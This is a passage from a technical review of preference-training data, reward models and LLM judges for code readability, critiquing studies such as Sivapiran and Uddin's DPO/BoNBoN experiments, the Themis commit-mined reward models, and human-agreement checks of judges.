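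For the quality pairs, the researchers used a different prompt for each preference and "applied similar modifications across all five evaluation dimensions". They describe no step in which a person or model compared two answers for readability. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Sivapiran, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the study, repeats this account and adds no such step. The label was probably still pass or fail, even though the prompt changed.

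If so, a readability pair doesn't isolate readability. Both answers respond to the same prompt for readable code, so the prompt gives DPO no difference to learn from. The consistent difference is that one answer passed its tests and the other didn't.

Suppose a model answers the rainfall task from earlier with the clear loop but leaves out the two lines that reset the count after rain. The function is still easy to read, but it returns 3 for `[0, 0, 3, 0]` when the right answer is 2. The cryptic one-liner returns 2. A pass-or-fail label makes the one-liner the chosen answer, so the model learns to prefer it from a pair that was meant to teach readability. Other pairs will favor the clearer answer. If a model's clear answers are no more likely to pass than its unclear ones, these cases cancel out and the model learns nothing about readability from 12,000 pairs. If clear answers do pass more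 often, the model learns something about readability, but only as a side effect of learning to prefer code that passes.

The tests also add noise. The model writes tests with each answer, so a correct and readable function can fail if the model gets an expected result wrong.

Sivapiran and Uddin illustrate readability with two functions that find the longest prefix shared by a list of strings. Both use the same algorithm, but one has names like `shortest_string` and ordinary spacing, while the other has names like `m` and `st` and crams statements together. This pair is much better than any their pass-or-fail labelling rule could produce, because both functions should pass the same tests and the rule therefore cannot mark the second as rejected.

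The rainfall functions show how the choice of pair changes what a model can learn:

| Chosen | Rejected | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptic one-liner, passes | Clear loop without the reset, fails | Correctness |
| Clear loop, passes | Cryptic one-liner, passes | Readability, mixed with length and the docstring |
| Clear loop, passes | Same loop with single-letter names, passes | Quality of names |

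To build pairs like those in the second row, a developer would run all the answers to a task against the same tests, discard the failures, and have programmers or a judge compare the rest for clarity. The pipeline already writes several answers per task, so many tasks should have more than one passing answer to compare. But someone or something then has to judge readability, which wasn't necessary with pass-or-fail labels. Pairs like the one in the third row need no judge, because a program can replace good names with bad ones, but a model would learn nothing about structure from them.

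The researchers argue that their pairs did capture quality, because the coding models improved on all five preferences and the preferences responded differently. However, base Qwen's readability score fell from 1.31 to 1.22 with DPO and barely changed with BoNBoN, at 1.32. Even a rise on all five would be weak evidence, since a model that only learned to produce more working, on-topic answers might score higher on everything.

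### How BoNBoN differs from DPO

BoNBoN builds on best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers, a reward ranks them, and the user gets the top one. If there are no ties, that answer beats an ordinary single answer with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), or 89% of the time when *n* is 8. The drawback is that every request costs *n* answers. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, trained a model to imitate the best-of-*n* result in a single attempt, using the best and worst of its own samples:

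$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(d_\theta(y_{\text{best}})-d_\theta(y_{\text{worst}})-m_n\big)^2\Big], \qquad m_n=(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

Here *d* compares the probability the model gives an answer with the probability the reference model gives it, as in DPO. The first term is SFT on the best answer. The second sets a target *mₙ* for the gap between the best and worst answers, equal to the average gap that true best-of-*n* sampling would produce. This target is 1 when *n* is 2 and about 18 when *n* is 8. BoNBoN penalizes a gap wider than *mₙ*, whereas DPO always rewards widening the gap, though by less as the gap grows.

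Without the SFT term, a model can widen the gap by making both answers less probable, as long as the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other answers, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. In their experiments on dialogue and summarization, matching BoNBoN's win rate with other methods could nearly double the average length of an answer. The extra length could inflate readability scores if the judge favors long answers.

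However, BoNBoN needs a ranking, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't provide one because all the passing answers tie for best and all the failing ones tie for worst. With Sivapiran and Uddin's pairs, the method still combines SFT with a comparison of two answers, but the mathematical justification for its target gap no longer holds.

### The readability scores

GPT-3.5 graded each model's answers to CODAL's 100 readability tasks on a ten-point scale. The average scores were as follows:

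| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT and DPO | SFT and BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 8.35 | 8.27 | 8.22 | 8.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 7.04 | 7.14 | 7.12 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 6.03 | 4.52 | 6.45 | 6.42 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| CodeLlama-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
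| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, base | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| CodeLlama-7B, base | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Across the five instruction-tuned models, readability fell by an average of 0.02 points with DPO and 0.05 with BoNBoN. The researchers give no margins of error. If ratings typically vary by two points from answer to answer, an average over 100 answers has a standard error of 0.2, so the changes for Qwen and the larger DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. Llama's gain of about 0.4 is more promising but still small.

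The researchers think Qwen's results stayed flat because it already scored well on quality before training. That is reasonable for Qwen, but the small DeepSeek model started at 4.48, with plenty of room to improve, and got worse.

The SFT scores are further evidence that the pairs carried little information about readability. If the chosen answers had been more readable than the model's usual work, imitating them should have raised its score. Instead, readability fell after SFT in four of the five instruction-tuned models. Llama's score dropped by a point and a half before DPO or BoNBoN raised it again. The source of the pairs may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers list one correctness set and one quality set for each of the five model families, and none specifically for the instruction-tuned versions. If those versions trained on answers from their base counterparts, they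 weren't learning from their own answers, and SFT may have pulled them towards rougher work.

Sivapiran and Uddin chose GPT-3.5 as the judge after comparing three models' ratings with human ratings on 200 CODAL problems, 40 for each preference. GPT-3.5 agreed most closely with the human ratings. Its weighted kappa was 0.38 when ratings could differ by up to one point and 0.64 when they could differ by up to three points, which is about seven times Llama's readability gain.

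### A 75% gain from 0.48 to 0.84

The study's biggest success was the base version of CodeLlama-7B, whose average quality score across the five preferences rose 75%, from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. The instruction-tuned version was the worst failure, falling from 0.60 to 0.44 with DPO and 0.37 with BoNBoN. The researchers call this drop catastrophic and attribute it to "fundamental incompatibilities between model architecture and alignment techniques". But the two versions share an architecture, so that can't explain why one improved and the other got worse.

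The researchers defend using relative gains with a survey of 30 practitioners, half of whom said they prioritize relative improvement over absolute performance. However, the survey's example compared a large gain that reached 80% overall with a small one that reached 85%, a choice few developers would face with a model scoring 0.84 out of 10.

The scores also shouldn't be possible under the formula Sivapiran and Uddin give, which averages ratings that are each at least 1 and so can't produce a score below 1. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 10 in some places and from 1 to 10 in others. Some answers must have counted as zero, perhaps because they were empty or because the scoring program couldn't find a rating, but the researchers don't explain this.

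The zeros could account for the whole improvement. An average of 0.50 over 100 readability tasks is 50 points in total. If usable answers earned about 5 points each, ten of CodeLlama's answers were usable before training, and about 18 were usable after BoNBoN raised the average to 0.91. The model would then have learned to produce usable answers more often, but not more readable ones.

This is plausible for base models, which often continue a prompt instead of answering it, but much harder to believe of the instruction-tuned CodeLlama. Weyssow and colleagues, with GPT-3.5 as judge, gave the same model an average of 6.00 on the same benchmark, ten times the 0.60 here. A misplaced decimal point doesn't explain the gap, because the scores for instruction following, 4.86 and 0.76, don't differ by a factor of ten. The model still worked, solving 31.7% of HumanEval+ in the new study and 33.2% in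 the old one. A fault in the prompts or in the handling of the model's output seems more likely. Until someone rules that out, neither CodeLlama result is much evidence about preference training.

### Whether quality improves more reliably than correctness

Sivapiran and Uddin recommend that developers train for quality first because quality responds more predictably to training. Their summary figures for the instruction-tuned models are less clear-cut. Training improved 53% of quality results, with an average gain of 10.6%, and 51% of correctness results, with an average gain of 4.9%.

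The full scores give the recommendation some support, because quality scores rose more often than scores on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions. After DPO or BoNBoN, 24 of the 50 quality scores for instruction-tuned models (five models, five preferences and two methods) were higher than before training. Of the 40 scores on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, 8 rose, 23 fell and 9 stayed the same.

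But ten of the 24 increases came from Llama. For Qwen and the two DeepSeek models together, the average relative change in quality was about zero. The reported 10.6% probably leaves out the decreases, because the 24 increases alone average about 11%, while all 50 changes average about −3%. Even Llama's gains with DPO were much larger for instruction following (1.67 points) and efficiency (1.64) than for readability (0.42), which is roughly what one would expect from pairs that favor working answers.

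The evidence that correctness is fragile also depends partly on very small numbers. The "catastrophic" 40% drop reported for base CodeLlama matches its fall on HumanEval from 3.0% to 1.8% with DPO. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the model went from solving five to three. The same model solved 56% of MBPP before training, which again suggests a problem with how HumanEval handled its output.

It is also unclear whether better quality scores came with a drop in correctness, as they did when DPO followed SFT on CodeUltraFeedback. The researchers trained separately for quality and correctness but report only one set of test results for each method, without saying which training produced them.

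### What a model can learn from itself

Despite these results, using a model's own answers has advantages. They require no human labels and no fees to the owner of a stronger model, and they can be easier to learn from. Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own passing answers, and it scored 67.1% on HumanEval+, compared with 65.9% when GPT-4o wrote the answers. They caution that this advantage holds only when the stronger model isn't too far ahead. Gui and colleagues also got better results from the best and worst of a model's own samples than from the ready-made pairs in their datasets.

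Self-generated pairs also keep DPO from learning a stronger model's general style. DPO could learn that style from CodeUltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer but not the rejected one. When one model writes both answers, they are written in much the same way, so the remaining differences are more likely to matter, provided the label reflects the right difference.

Those shared habits are also the main risk. Sivapiran and Uddin acknowledge that their pairs may encode a model's own style, and Sivapiran lists the lack of any test on another model's pairs as a limitation. If a model nearly always uses single-letter names, both answers in a pair will have them, so DPO can't learn from the contrast that they are a problem. SFT on the chosen answers then strengthens the habit. Better labels would help only if some of the model's answers already had descriptive names for a judge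 to choose.

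## Mining preferences from code changes that developers merged

Developers compare two versions of the same code whenever they tidy a program. Suppose someone replaces the cryptic rainfall function with the clear loop and labels the change "clean up dry spell calculation", and the project's maintainers accept it. Both versions work, so the resulting preference pair doesn't mix readability with passing tests, as Sivapiran and Uddin's pairs did. The preference also comes from the people responsible for the code instead of GPT-3.5.

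A commit is a saved change to code, and open-source projects have published millions of them. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) used commits to train reward models that score code on five criteria, one of which combines readability and maintainability. Their largest model scored the tidier version higher in 90% of the readability pairs they had mined themselves, but in only 59% of a small set of maintainability pairs from another benchmark.

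### CodeFavor, an earlier attempt

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made preference pairs from commits to train a family of models called CodeFavor. They gave 22,469 Python commits to Llama-3-70B, which explained each change and discarded those that were trivial or ambiguous. For the rest, it rewrote both versions of the code to emphasize the difference, and added a task and a criterion. This produced 20,641 pairs. They made another 41,595 pairs by having the same model criticize and revise a smaller model's drafts.

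Neither set is well suited to teaching readability. Because the code was rewritten, CodeFavor never trained on the developers' own code. The researchers also removed comments from the second set, partly because a model's comments can make faulty code seem correct. Removing them makes sense for training a model to spot bugs, but comments also affect how easy code is to read.

Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has no readability criterion either. Of its 1,364 pairs, 660 test correctness, 352 efficiency and 207 security. The other 145 record which of two answers developers would rather use. These pairs come closest to measuring readability, but a developer might choose an answer because it runs faster or handles more cases. Developers also often disagree or have no preference. The researchers started with 309 tasks for this part and kept only the pairs on which three developers' choices didn't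 conflict.

Labelling by hand took 23.4 person-minutes per pair. At that rate, labelling the 126,586 commit pairs in the Themis training data would have taken about 49,000 person-hours.

### From a commit to a preference pair

The Themis pipeline starts with a public archive of GitHub, from which it takes about 28 million commits that each change one file. According to *Themis-Git-Commits*, the data card for this collection, the archive copy ends in early 2022, before many developers were using language models to write code, so the code reflects human habits.

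Paul and colleagues kept commits from projects with at least 15 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), five contributors and ten reported issues. As evidence that the project had accepted the change, they also required that the commit belong to a merged pull request (a set of proposed changes that maintainers have added to the project) and that nobody had later reverted it.

The researchers next identified what each commit was for. They used open language models from the Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax families to generate search terms for each of the five criteria. The terms for readability and maintainability include "clean up", "readable", "deeply nest", "dead code" and "test coverage". The researchers trained a small classifier for each criterion on the commits that matched the search terms, then used the classifiers to find more commits of the same kind.

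Several large language models then read each change and rated from 1 to 5 how much it improved the code on the criterion. The researchers dropped changes with several purposes or no clear purpose. For each remaining change, a model wrote a task that either version of the code could answer, in a style such as a Stack Overflow question or a graduate assignment. The researchers instructed the model to write a task that would be equally likely to lead a competent developer to either version, and not to refer to the two solutions. Both versions therefore answer the same neutral task, whereas the competing models in CodeUltraFeedback received differently worded principles.

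Finally, language models voted on which version was better. So the pairs contain human code and a human decision to merge, but models supplied most of what turns them into labelled examples:

| Part of a commit pair | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The two versions of the code | Developers |
| The decision to merge the change | Developers |
| The search terms for readability | Language models |
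| The criterion the change improved | A classifier, then language models |
| The size of the improvement | Language models |
| The task that both versions answer | A language model |
| The final preference label | A vote by language models |

A merge is also limited evidence of readability because maintainers accept a pull request as a whole, and it can contain several commits. A reviewer who wanted the bug fix in one commit may barely have looked at the tidying in another.

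The developer's idea of tidying may be unusual too. "Simplify" is one of the search terms, and a programmer who likes one-liners could use that word for a commit that replaces the clear rainfall loop with the cryptic version. The models would probably reject the pair, but then the filter is replacing the developer's judgement with theirs. The final dataset mostly contains changes that a project merged and several language models accepted. This filtering should remove many bad labels, but it also removes good changes that the models wrongly reject.

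### How much of the data is about readability

The training set has 354,010 pairs, according to the project's *Themis* overview page. They cover correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability, in eight languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

Only 36% of the pairs come from commits. Another 77,153 pairs come from a dataset built for code search, 54,969 contain bugs that a model inserted on purpose, and 37,690 are synthetic security fixes. Most of the rest are pairs of contest programs that differ in speed, memory use or correctness.

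The paper's appendix gives the size of each source but not the number of readability pairs. Judging by the source descriptions, nearly all of those pairs must be among the 126,586 commits, which also cover the other four criteria. In the project's benchmark, built with the same pipeline, about 40% of the commit pairs concern readability and maintainability. If the training commits have a similar mix, there are about 50,000 such pairs, or 14% of the training set. This estimate is rough, but readability almost certainly makes up a minority of the data.

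### Training the reward model

Paul and colleagues trained six reward models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, starting from Qwen3, a family of open language models. They first trained the models on about 110,000 mostly general preference pairs, to teach them what people tend to like in an answer, and then on the code pairs.

A prompt defines the criterion for the reward model. About 65% of the training examples came with a single criterion, 20% came with all five and 15% had none. The readability prompt mentions descriptive names, consistent formatting, dividing code into modules, and comments where necessary, so it is broader than the CodeUltraFeedback rubric, which was mostly about comments.

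For a criterion prompt *p*, a task *x*, a chosen answer *y_c* and a rejected answer *y_r*, training minimizes a loss with three parts. With one sign corrected, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma(r_c-r_r) + \lambda\log p_\theta(y_c\mid p,x) - \mu\,(r_c+r_r)^2\Big]$$

where *r_c* and *r_r* are the scores of the two answers. The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. It makes the reward model keep practising as a language model, so that its internal representations stay useful for more than separating the training pairs. The third keeps the two scores centred around zero.

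The paper prints a plus sign in front of *μ*, which would have the opposite effect. A pair scored 6 and 4 has the same Bradley-Terry loss as a pair scored 1 and −1, because both gaps are 2. With a plus sign, the total loss would be lower for 6 and 4 than for 1 and −1, and lower still for 106 and 104, so training could keep reducing the loss forever by raising both scores together.

This is almost certainly a misprint, because the *Themis* overview page calls the term a "magnitude penalty". Paul and colleagues also found that setting *μ* to 0.1 or 0.5 restricted the variation in scores too much and reduced accuracy, as a penalty would.

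The additional terms seem to help. Without them, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on readability and maintainability fell from 86.06% to 82.55%. Leaving out the first training stage as well reduced it to 80.58%.

### Accuracy on readability pairs

The project's benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, has 8,866 pairs of code versions, 1,499 of them about readability and maintainability. A reward model scores the two versions separately and gets the pair right if the preferred version scores higher. Paul and colleagues mined 1,371 of the 1,499 pairs from commits. The other 128, from the existing benchmark NoFunEval, are Python maintainability fixes that a static-analysis tool had verified.

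| Model | Trained mainly on | All 1,499 pairs | Mined commits | NoFunEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | Five criteria | 87.59% | 90.23% | 59.38% |
| Themis-RM-8B | Five criteria | 86.06% | 88.40% | 60.94% |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | Five criteria | 78.79% | 80.01% | 65.62% |
| Athene-RM-70B | General preferences | 75.45% | 77.46% | 53.91% |
| CodeScaler-8B | Test outcomes | 73.45% | 74.98% | 57.03% |
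| AceCodeRM-32B | Test outcomes | 46.36% | 47.92% | 29.69% |

AceCodeRM-32B was right on 73.67% of the benchmark's correctness pairs but scored slightly below chance on readability, as one would expect from a model that has learned only which programs pass tests. However, CodeScaler-8B also learned from test outcomes, and it did nearly as well on readability as Athene, a general-purpose model almost nine times its size. Training on tests doesn't teach a model to judge readability, but apparently a model that already has this ability can keep it.

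AceCodeRM was right on only about 30% of the NoFunEval pairs. Reversing its choices would have raised that to about 70%, higher than any model tested, so it seems to have consistently preferred the code from before the fix. One possible reason is that maintainability fixes often delete code, and a model trained to favor complete solutions may treat shorter code as unfinished. Comparing its accuracy on fixes that add lines with its accuracy on fixes that remove them would test this.

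The NoFunEval results are also the main reason to be cautious about Themis. The largest Themis model beat the smallest by ten points on the mined pairs but scored six points below it on NoFunEval. The best score on NoFunEval's 128 pairs, 67.19%, came from a general-purpose reward model with 1.8 billion parameters, which the largest Themis model beat by 26 points on the mined pairs. With so few pairs, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the exact ranking is unreliable. However, the largest Themis model's fall from 90% on the mined pairs to 59% on NoFunEval is too large to be due to chance.

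The most likely reason Themis's accuracy dropped on NoFunEval is that it learned the kind of tidying its own pipeline selects, which overlaps only partly with the kind NoFunEval tests. Outside data in general is not the problem, because the largest Themis model was right on 96% of the security pairs taken from CodePrefBench. The NoFunEval pairs may also be harder, since Athene's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points too, and a fix that satisfies a static-analysis tool might change only one line of a long file.

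### Judges that score far below 50%

Some of the lowest scores came from models that read a criterion and write out a judgment before giving a score. LMUnit, which has 72 billion parameters, got 11.81% on readability and maintainability. Two versions of R3, a rubric-reading model, got 24.95% and 27.22%.

These results don't mean that the judges prefer messy code. If LMUnit had picked a winner in every pair, it would have chosen the worse version 88% of the time, and reversing its verdicts would have beaten the largest Themis model. It is hard to believe that a judge would prefer worse code so reliably.

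Ties are a better explanation, because a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often give both versions a 4, especially if they differ by only a few names. Paul and colleagues blame the low resolution of scores written as text. They don't say how they counted ties, but the numbers would make sense if a tie counted as a wrong answer. For example, if LMUnit tied on 80% of pairs and was right on 59% of the rest, it would score just under 12%. With half credit for each tie, it would score about 52%.

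So these judges may be no worse than chance when they give two answers different scores, but they would still be poor rewards for small improvements in readability. If every answer in a GRPO group gets a 4, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. The Themis models output continuous scores, so they can nearly always rank two answers, although a small gap may be only noise.

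### What the models may have learned instead

Paul and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the recipe missing. These are the results on the readability and maintainability pairs:

| Version of Themis-RM-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full training | 86.06% |
| No criterion prompts | 82.05% |
| Readability and maintainability pairs only | 71.11% |
| Correctness pairs only | 62.34% |

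Criterion prompts improved accuracy by four points. Listing all five criteria at once in the prompt removed most of that gain, reducing the fully trained model's accuracy to 82.52%. This suggests that the model uses the prompt to select what to evaluate.

The model trained only on readability and maintainability did surprisingly badly. On that criterion it scored 15 points below the full model, and also below Athene, which had no special training on code. On the other criteria, specialists trailed the full model by between one and eight points. Paul and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage to positive transfer, meaning that learning one criterion helps with another. But the full model also had far more data, perhaps seven times as many pairs if the estimate of 50,000 is about right. Training each specialist and a mixed model on the same number of pairs would show whether variety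 or quantity made the difference. The researchers controlled for dataset size this way when they compared programming languages.

Another possibility is that the full model got better at telling newer code from older code. In a typical commit pair, the later version is the preferred one, whatever the criterion. Later versions may use newer library functions, check for more errors, or fix bugs that users reported. A model could learn these signs from the security and correctness commits, then use them on the readability ones. However, the NoFunEval pairs also come from commits, so a model relying only on these signs should have done better there, unless those fixes were too small to contain many of them.

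Some readability pairs probably also reward correctness. Paul and colleagues found that training on correctness helped with the other criteria more than training on those criteria helped with correctness. They attribute this to other improvements often coming with functional changes. Their rating scale also allowed occasional unrelated edits, even in changes that scored a 4. If a developer renames several variables and fixes an off-by-one error in the same commit, the pair doesn't show which change made the new version better.

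The search terms may also favor shorter code. Of those for readability and maintainability, 14 are about "dead" or "unused" code, such as unused variables, and none is about comments. Commits that match these 14 terms will usually make a file shorter. A reward model trained on many such pairs might learn that shorter code is better, the opposite of the bias towards commenting in CodeUltraFeedback. A policy trained with that reward could write code like the cryptic rainfall function. Two things would be easy to measure: how often the shorter version is preferred in the training data, and how well a rule that always picks the shorter version does on the benchmark.

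The benchmark can't rule out these shortcuts because its mined pairs went through the same pipeline as the training data. The training commits date from before March 2019 and the benchmark commits from June 2019 to January 2021, and they come from different projects, so a model can't score well by memorizing files. But if the search terms favor deletions or the voting models favor a certain style, both sets will have the same bias, and a model that learned it will score higher.

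### Using the scores as a reward

Paul and colleagues built the Themis models to provide rewards for training code-writing models. They didn't train a code-writing model in their paper, but they tested how well the reward models might do that job. In one test, they scored 40 solutions to each of a set of contest problems, written by several language models, and checked whether the correct solutions scored highest. In another, they used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered in ways known to fool judges. The largest Themis model chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of these pairs, depending on the language, while Athene did so in 52% to 54%.

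Both tests measure correctness. A model that isn't swayed by a comment claiming that broken code works may still overrate code that merely looks tidy. The readability pairs also don't show how the scores behave on a policy's output, because people wrote all 1,499 of them.

Before any training, a developer could quickly check the reward by taking working programs written by a language model and changing one feature at a time. For the rainfall task, they could score the cryptic function with and without its three comments, then score the clear loop with good names and with single letters. If the comments raised the score more than the clear loop did, a policy trained on that reward could easily earn it without writing clearer code.

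## Checking a language-model judge against programmers

Checking a judge against programmers before training on its labels is difficult because programmers disagree with each other about readability. When nine students rated 124 Java methods, their agreement was only 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even so, three leading models from 2026 matched the group's typical rating less closely than individual students did.

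### How to run the check

Several programmers independently rate each item in a test sample without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge's rate of agreement with the programmers is then compared with their rate of agreement with each other. A judge that agrees with programmers 70% of the time is poor if they agree with each other 90% of the time, but hard to fault if they agree with each other only 70% of the time.

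The developer then gives the judge every pair again with the answers swapped. A judge that responds to the code should pick the same answer, even though its letter has changed.

Some pairs should also differ in only one property. For example, one version of the rainfall loop could use descriptive names and the other single-letter names. The developer could also pair the loop with a copy that differs only in an added first line attributing it to a senior engineer. The judge should have no preference between the loop and this copy.

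Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a programmer and a judge compare 100 pairs, each with a commented and an uncommented version of a function, and each picks the commented version 80 times. They both pick it 67 times, both reject it 7 times and disagree on the other 26 pairs, so they agree on 74%. But two raters who each picked the commented version at random 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs on average. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Weyssow and colleagues used, corrects for this chance agreement and is only (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19.

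Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D_o* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D_e* is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.26 / 0.32, which is again 0.19. Alpha works with any number of raters, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

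### Why a judge can seem to beat people

The figure of 0.23 comes from *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed student ratings from the dataset of Scalabrino and colleagues. Researchers usually combine such ratings into one label, often the median, and measure the judge's agreement with that label. Mistral Large, the best commercial judge in an earlier study of these methods, had an alpha of 0.28 with the median. This is higher than the students' 0.23, so the judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

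The comparison is unfair because, like Buse and Weimer's classifier, the judge only has to match a combined rating. He and colleagues gave the students the same advantage by comparing each one with the median of the other eight:

| Rater | Alpha with the median rating |
|---|---|
| One student, against the other eight | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 |
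| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 |
| SE-Jury | 0.46 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 |

The three newer models did significantly worse than the students. SE-Jury, which combines several judging strategies, and CodeVisionary, in which several model agents negotiate a score, did at least as well as a student, even though both ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. This is encouraging for readability, but neither method consistently improved results on code summaries and commit messages.

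Low alphas don't necessarily rule out the newer models as sources of preference pairs. Alpha falls if a judge is consistently harsher than people, but a judge that takes one point off every answer still ranks the answers correctly. On a second measure, based on the distance between a judge's score and each student's, the same three models got between 0.85 and 0.88, where 0 is a random scorer and 1 is a human rater. These results are less impressive than they look, because Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, got 0.61. The students' scores were only slightly closer to each other than random scores were, so the gap between a random scorer and a human one was small. He and colleagues concluded that these ratings can't support a full ranking of the judges.

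He and colleagues also cast doubt on claims that language-model judges do better than people on the hardest cases. On the code summaries that people disputed most, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the median rating far better than the raters agreed with each other, but a human rater put in its place had a similar lead. A summary counts as disputed because its raters disagreed, so their agreement is bound to be low, and almost any other rater, human or model, will seem to do better.

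### What 73 experts preferred

Students' preferences may not match those of working programmers. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. The researchers built 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity (how far a program is split into functions and modules), complexity (how its running time and memory use grow with the input) or readability.

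Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option. Mokhova and colleagues deliberately reported no chance-corrected agreement, because they were studying matters of taste and didn't want to imply a correct answer. They reported the average gap between two experts' ratings of the same pair instead:

| Property | Gap between two experts | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
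|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 1.93 | 2.31 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| Complexity | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Modularity | 1.81 | 1.79 | 1.46 | 1.05 |
| Readability | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| All pairs | 1.74 | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.25 |

Two people choosing ratings from 0 to 5 uniformly at random would differ by 1.94 on average. The experts differed by almost exactly that much on commenting, and by 23% less on readability. This is only a rough correction for chance, because the experts didn't use all six ratings equally. Even so, it suggests that one expert's view on how heavily to comment a program is almost no help in predicting another's.

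Two features of the study make the better agreement on readability less impressive. A formula based on features such as line length and the number of loops decided which program was more readable, and the researchers selected pairs in which that program was also less complex, so the experts could have preferred it for its readability or its lower complexity. The annotation page also described how the two programs differed, so an expert could have answered from the description without reading much code.

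The model columns are not comparable with the experts' column, because they give each model's distance from the experts' average. As with the median in the student ratings, an average is easier to match than one person's ratings. A model can also get close to the average by giving every pair much the same rating, so a small gap can be misleading. Qwen3-Coder had the smallest gap on readability, 1.02, but the rank correlation between its readability ratings and the experts' was only 0.02. Claude had a larger gap but a correlation of 0.32, so its ranking of the pairs was much closer to the experts'.

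Most of the five models in this part of the study chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. This matters little to a developer who uses only the winner of each pair, as DPO does, but a developer who wanted to drop close calls or give them less weight couldn't identify them from such ratings. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose overall spread of ratings was close to the experts', especially for readability, but it often rated individual pairs wrongly.

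To find out why, the researchers read 20 of the complexity pairs on which at least one expert had disagreed with GPT-5 mini. They found that the model's judgments relied on assumptions about how the program would be used and on properties other than complexity, and that its reasons were sometimes weak. In one case it strongly preferred bubble sort, a sorting method known to be slow, over merge sort. Its stated reason was that this merge sort kept removing items from the front of a list, which is slow in Python. That is true, but merge sort would still normally be faster on a long list. Two of the three experts also preferred the bubble sort.

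Some of the disagreements come more from the pairs than from the model. One task was to choose items for a knapsack and return both the items and their total value. GPT-5 mini strongly preferred the slower program, partly because the faster one returned only the value. If so, the faster program didn't do the whole task, and no rating of the pair could isolate a preference about speed. A developer should therefore make test pairs by editing one property of a single program, instead of collecting two programs that happen to differ in it.

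### Judges that prefer a position

Mokhova and colleagues also tested whether 13 models chose the code they said they wanted. They offered each model two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then the two matching programs. They repeated the test with the options swapped. These are five of the results:

| Model | Chose the program matching its description | Chose the same option after a swap |
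|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 68% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B kept the same letter after every swap, so its 90% consistency, the highest of the five models, reflects a habit of choosing a position and doesn't measure its taste in code. A model that always answers "A" will match its own description perfectly as long as the descriptions and programs come in the same order.

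GPT-5 mini chose the program that matched its own description only 25% of the time, while a coin flip would give 50%. A breakdown by property would help explain this. For example, the model might reliably choose the heavily commented program after describing a preference for light commenting. Either way, a developer can't learn what a judge will reward by asking it. Asking both questions in one conversation didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing the model examples.

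Position matters in more realistic tests too. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used choices that programmers had made while coding, chatting with a model or requesting an edit. The researchers ran 13 judges on these pairs in both orders. This table shows the judge with the best accuracy on verdicts that survived the swap:

| Setting | Best judge | Correct, among verdicts that survived the swap | Correct, among all pairs | Other programmers agreeing with the user |
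|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 83.3% |
| Requested edits | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
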